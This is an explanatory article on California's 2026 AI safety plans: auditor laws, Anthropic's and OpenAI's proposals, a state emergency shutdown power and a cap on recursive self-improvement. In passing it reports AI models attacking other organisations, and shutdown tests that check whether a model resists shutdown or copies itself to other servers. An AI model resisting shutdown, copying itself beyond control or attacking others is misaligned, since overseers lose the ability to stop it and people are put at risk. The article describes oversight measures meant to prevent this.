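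In his September order, Newsom asked experts to consider a shutdown requirement but didn't impose one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up work on two laws he had signed that month.

SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of the plan in which a new commission would have written two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law. The advanced standards would have tested whether a model went well beyond compliance, and only specially approved auditors could have applied them.

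Neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor, since the governor's office presented mandatory outside oversight as a new idea in November. The laws regulate the auditors, and a developer in Texas could use an approved auditor as easily as a developer in San Francisco could. Any leverage the laws give California will depend on later rules that make audits compulsory.

Anthropic answered Newsom's order on 15 October with a proposal described in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*. Independent evaluators would report serious risks to the Attorney General. If he saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, he could ask a court to pause the model. The court's order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations, sent five days later, did not go as far as backing such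 court orders.

The state published its conclusions, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The three sets of proposals overlap a good deal:

| Question | OpenAI, 20 October | Anthropic, 15 October | The state, 18 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should outside auditors check developers' work? | Yes, from inside the companies | Yes, from inside the companies, with payment through a state-run fund | Yes, through licensed auditors whom the state might assign |
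| Should developers be able to shut models down? | Yes | Yes, but also to take narrower steps such as stopping one agent | Yes, and they would have to demonstrate it |
| Who could order a developer to stop? | No proposal for court orders | A court, at the Attorney General's request | State officials, with court review afterwards |

Auditors have a reason to want the state to help pay or choose them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters.

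Anthropic's letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use their presence in California to resist regulation. A court order against internal use or further research would work best on a developer with staff in the state, like Anthropic, yet the company did not limit its request to models on sale.

Factors other than location could also explain the companies' responses. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is circulating a draft federal bill with a similar role for the Commerce Department, so it may see California's law as a step towards a national rule. Public alarm after the summer's attacks made some new regulation likely, and a company that helps to write a law can make it easier to comply with. This explains OpenAI's October position well, because that position included the duties the company could meet and left out the court orders that could stop its work. It explains the August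 request less well, because OpenAI made it before Newsom ordered his review, although the attack had been public for a month by then and the company could expect lawmakers to respond.

Concentration may also make companies more willing to accept strict rules. A developer that has to delay a model worries partly about losing customers to rivals. If the rule delays OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI alike, each has less to fear, and *C*, the cost of obeying, falls for all of them. A rule on products sold in California would also cover all the sellers, including foreign ones. Having most of the main American competitors in one state helps a regulator with rules on work that never reaches customers, though Chinese and French developers would still escape those rules.

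### How the shutdown power would work

The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the November report with advice from the emergency services office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the recommended independent testing would cover every stage of training, development and deployment.

Officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, says the order would take effect at once. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The emergency services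 office would investigate afterwards.

Saxena (2026) writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power is meant for cases in which the developer can't or won't contain the danger itself. Anthropic's version would require a judge's decision first, which protects a company better against a mistaken order but could delay the response by hours in an emergency.

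Most of the computers are outside California, so the state's plan works mainly through the developers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test the procedures and check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

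An official in Sacramento would then give the order to people in San Francisco, and a cloud company in Texas would act on an arrangement it had already made with its customer. This avoids much of the difficulty of giving orders about machines in other states. Location is also more useful here than it is for ordinary rules, because a fine can wait for a court case, but an emergency order achieves little unless someone within the state's reach obeys it that day.

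The plan has a gap that California can't close by controlling developers. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable. This is especially true of models with published weights, including many of Meta's. Meta can't switch off copies that people elsewhere have downloaded, even if California pressures its staff in Menlo Park.

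### Why nobody has threatened to leave

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have threatened to leave California over the lawsuit or the November proposals. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance discussion of independent evaluation, according to CalMatters. The only departure involving a leading developer was by SpaceX, which moved its headquarters to Texas before it bought xAI.

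A shutdown power places little burden on a company unless the state uses it, but another recommendation could be far more burdensome. The state wants authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. These rules concern work inside laboratories, where California's leverage comes much more from having the developers in the state than from its market.

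If a cap slowed the hypothetical company's research enough to delay its new models by one month every year, at an assumed cost of $0.8 billion a month, obeying the cap would cost more than twice as much as moving to Texas, which would cost $380 million a year when spread over time. The company would gain by leaving if the cap didn't apply to work done in Texas. A threat to leave would then be much more believable than it was over SB 1047 or the restructuring, when a company could have escaped very little by moving.

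The companies' silence so far is only weak evidence that California can impose such a cap. They haven't seen the final wording, and threatening to leave so soon after their models attacked other organisations would look bad. They may also expect Congress to act. CalMatters reports that Wiener has won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. A federal cap would apply in Texas too, so the companies would gain nothing by moving there.

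### The draft bills and the next governor

The legislature hasn't passed any of the November plan. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena. To meet that deadline, they would have to work through most of their December break.

Newsom hasn't named the four lawmakers who drafted the bills, but CalMatters identifies two legislators with related proposals. Senator Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would prefer a special session, which would let the bills take effect immediately, but Becerra is more likely to call it.

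Becerra was slower than Newsom to support strict rules. When Newsom announced his order on 18 September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to its requirements, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra called the November report a starting point and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

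He may have changed his position because he no longer needed campaign donations, or because he now had a detailed plan to support. He hasn't said publicly whether he would accept the cap on self-improving AI, and his spokesman didn't immediately respond to CalMatters' request for comment on Newsom's plans.
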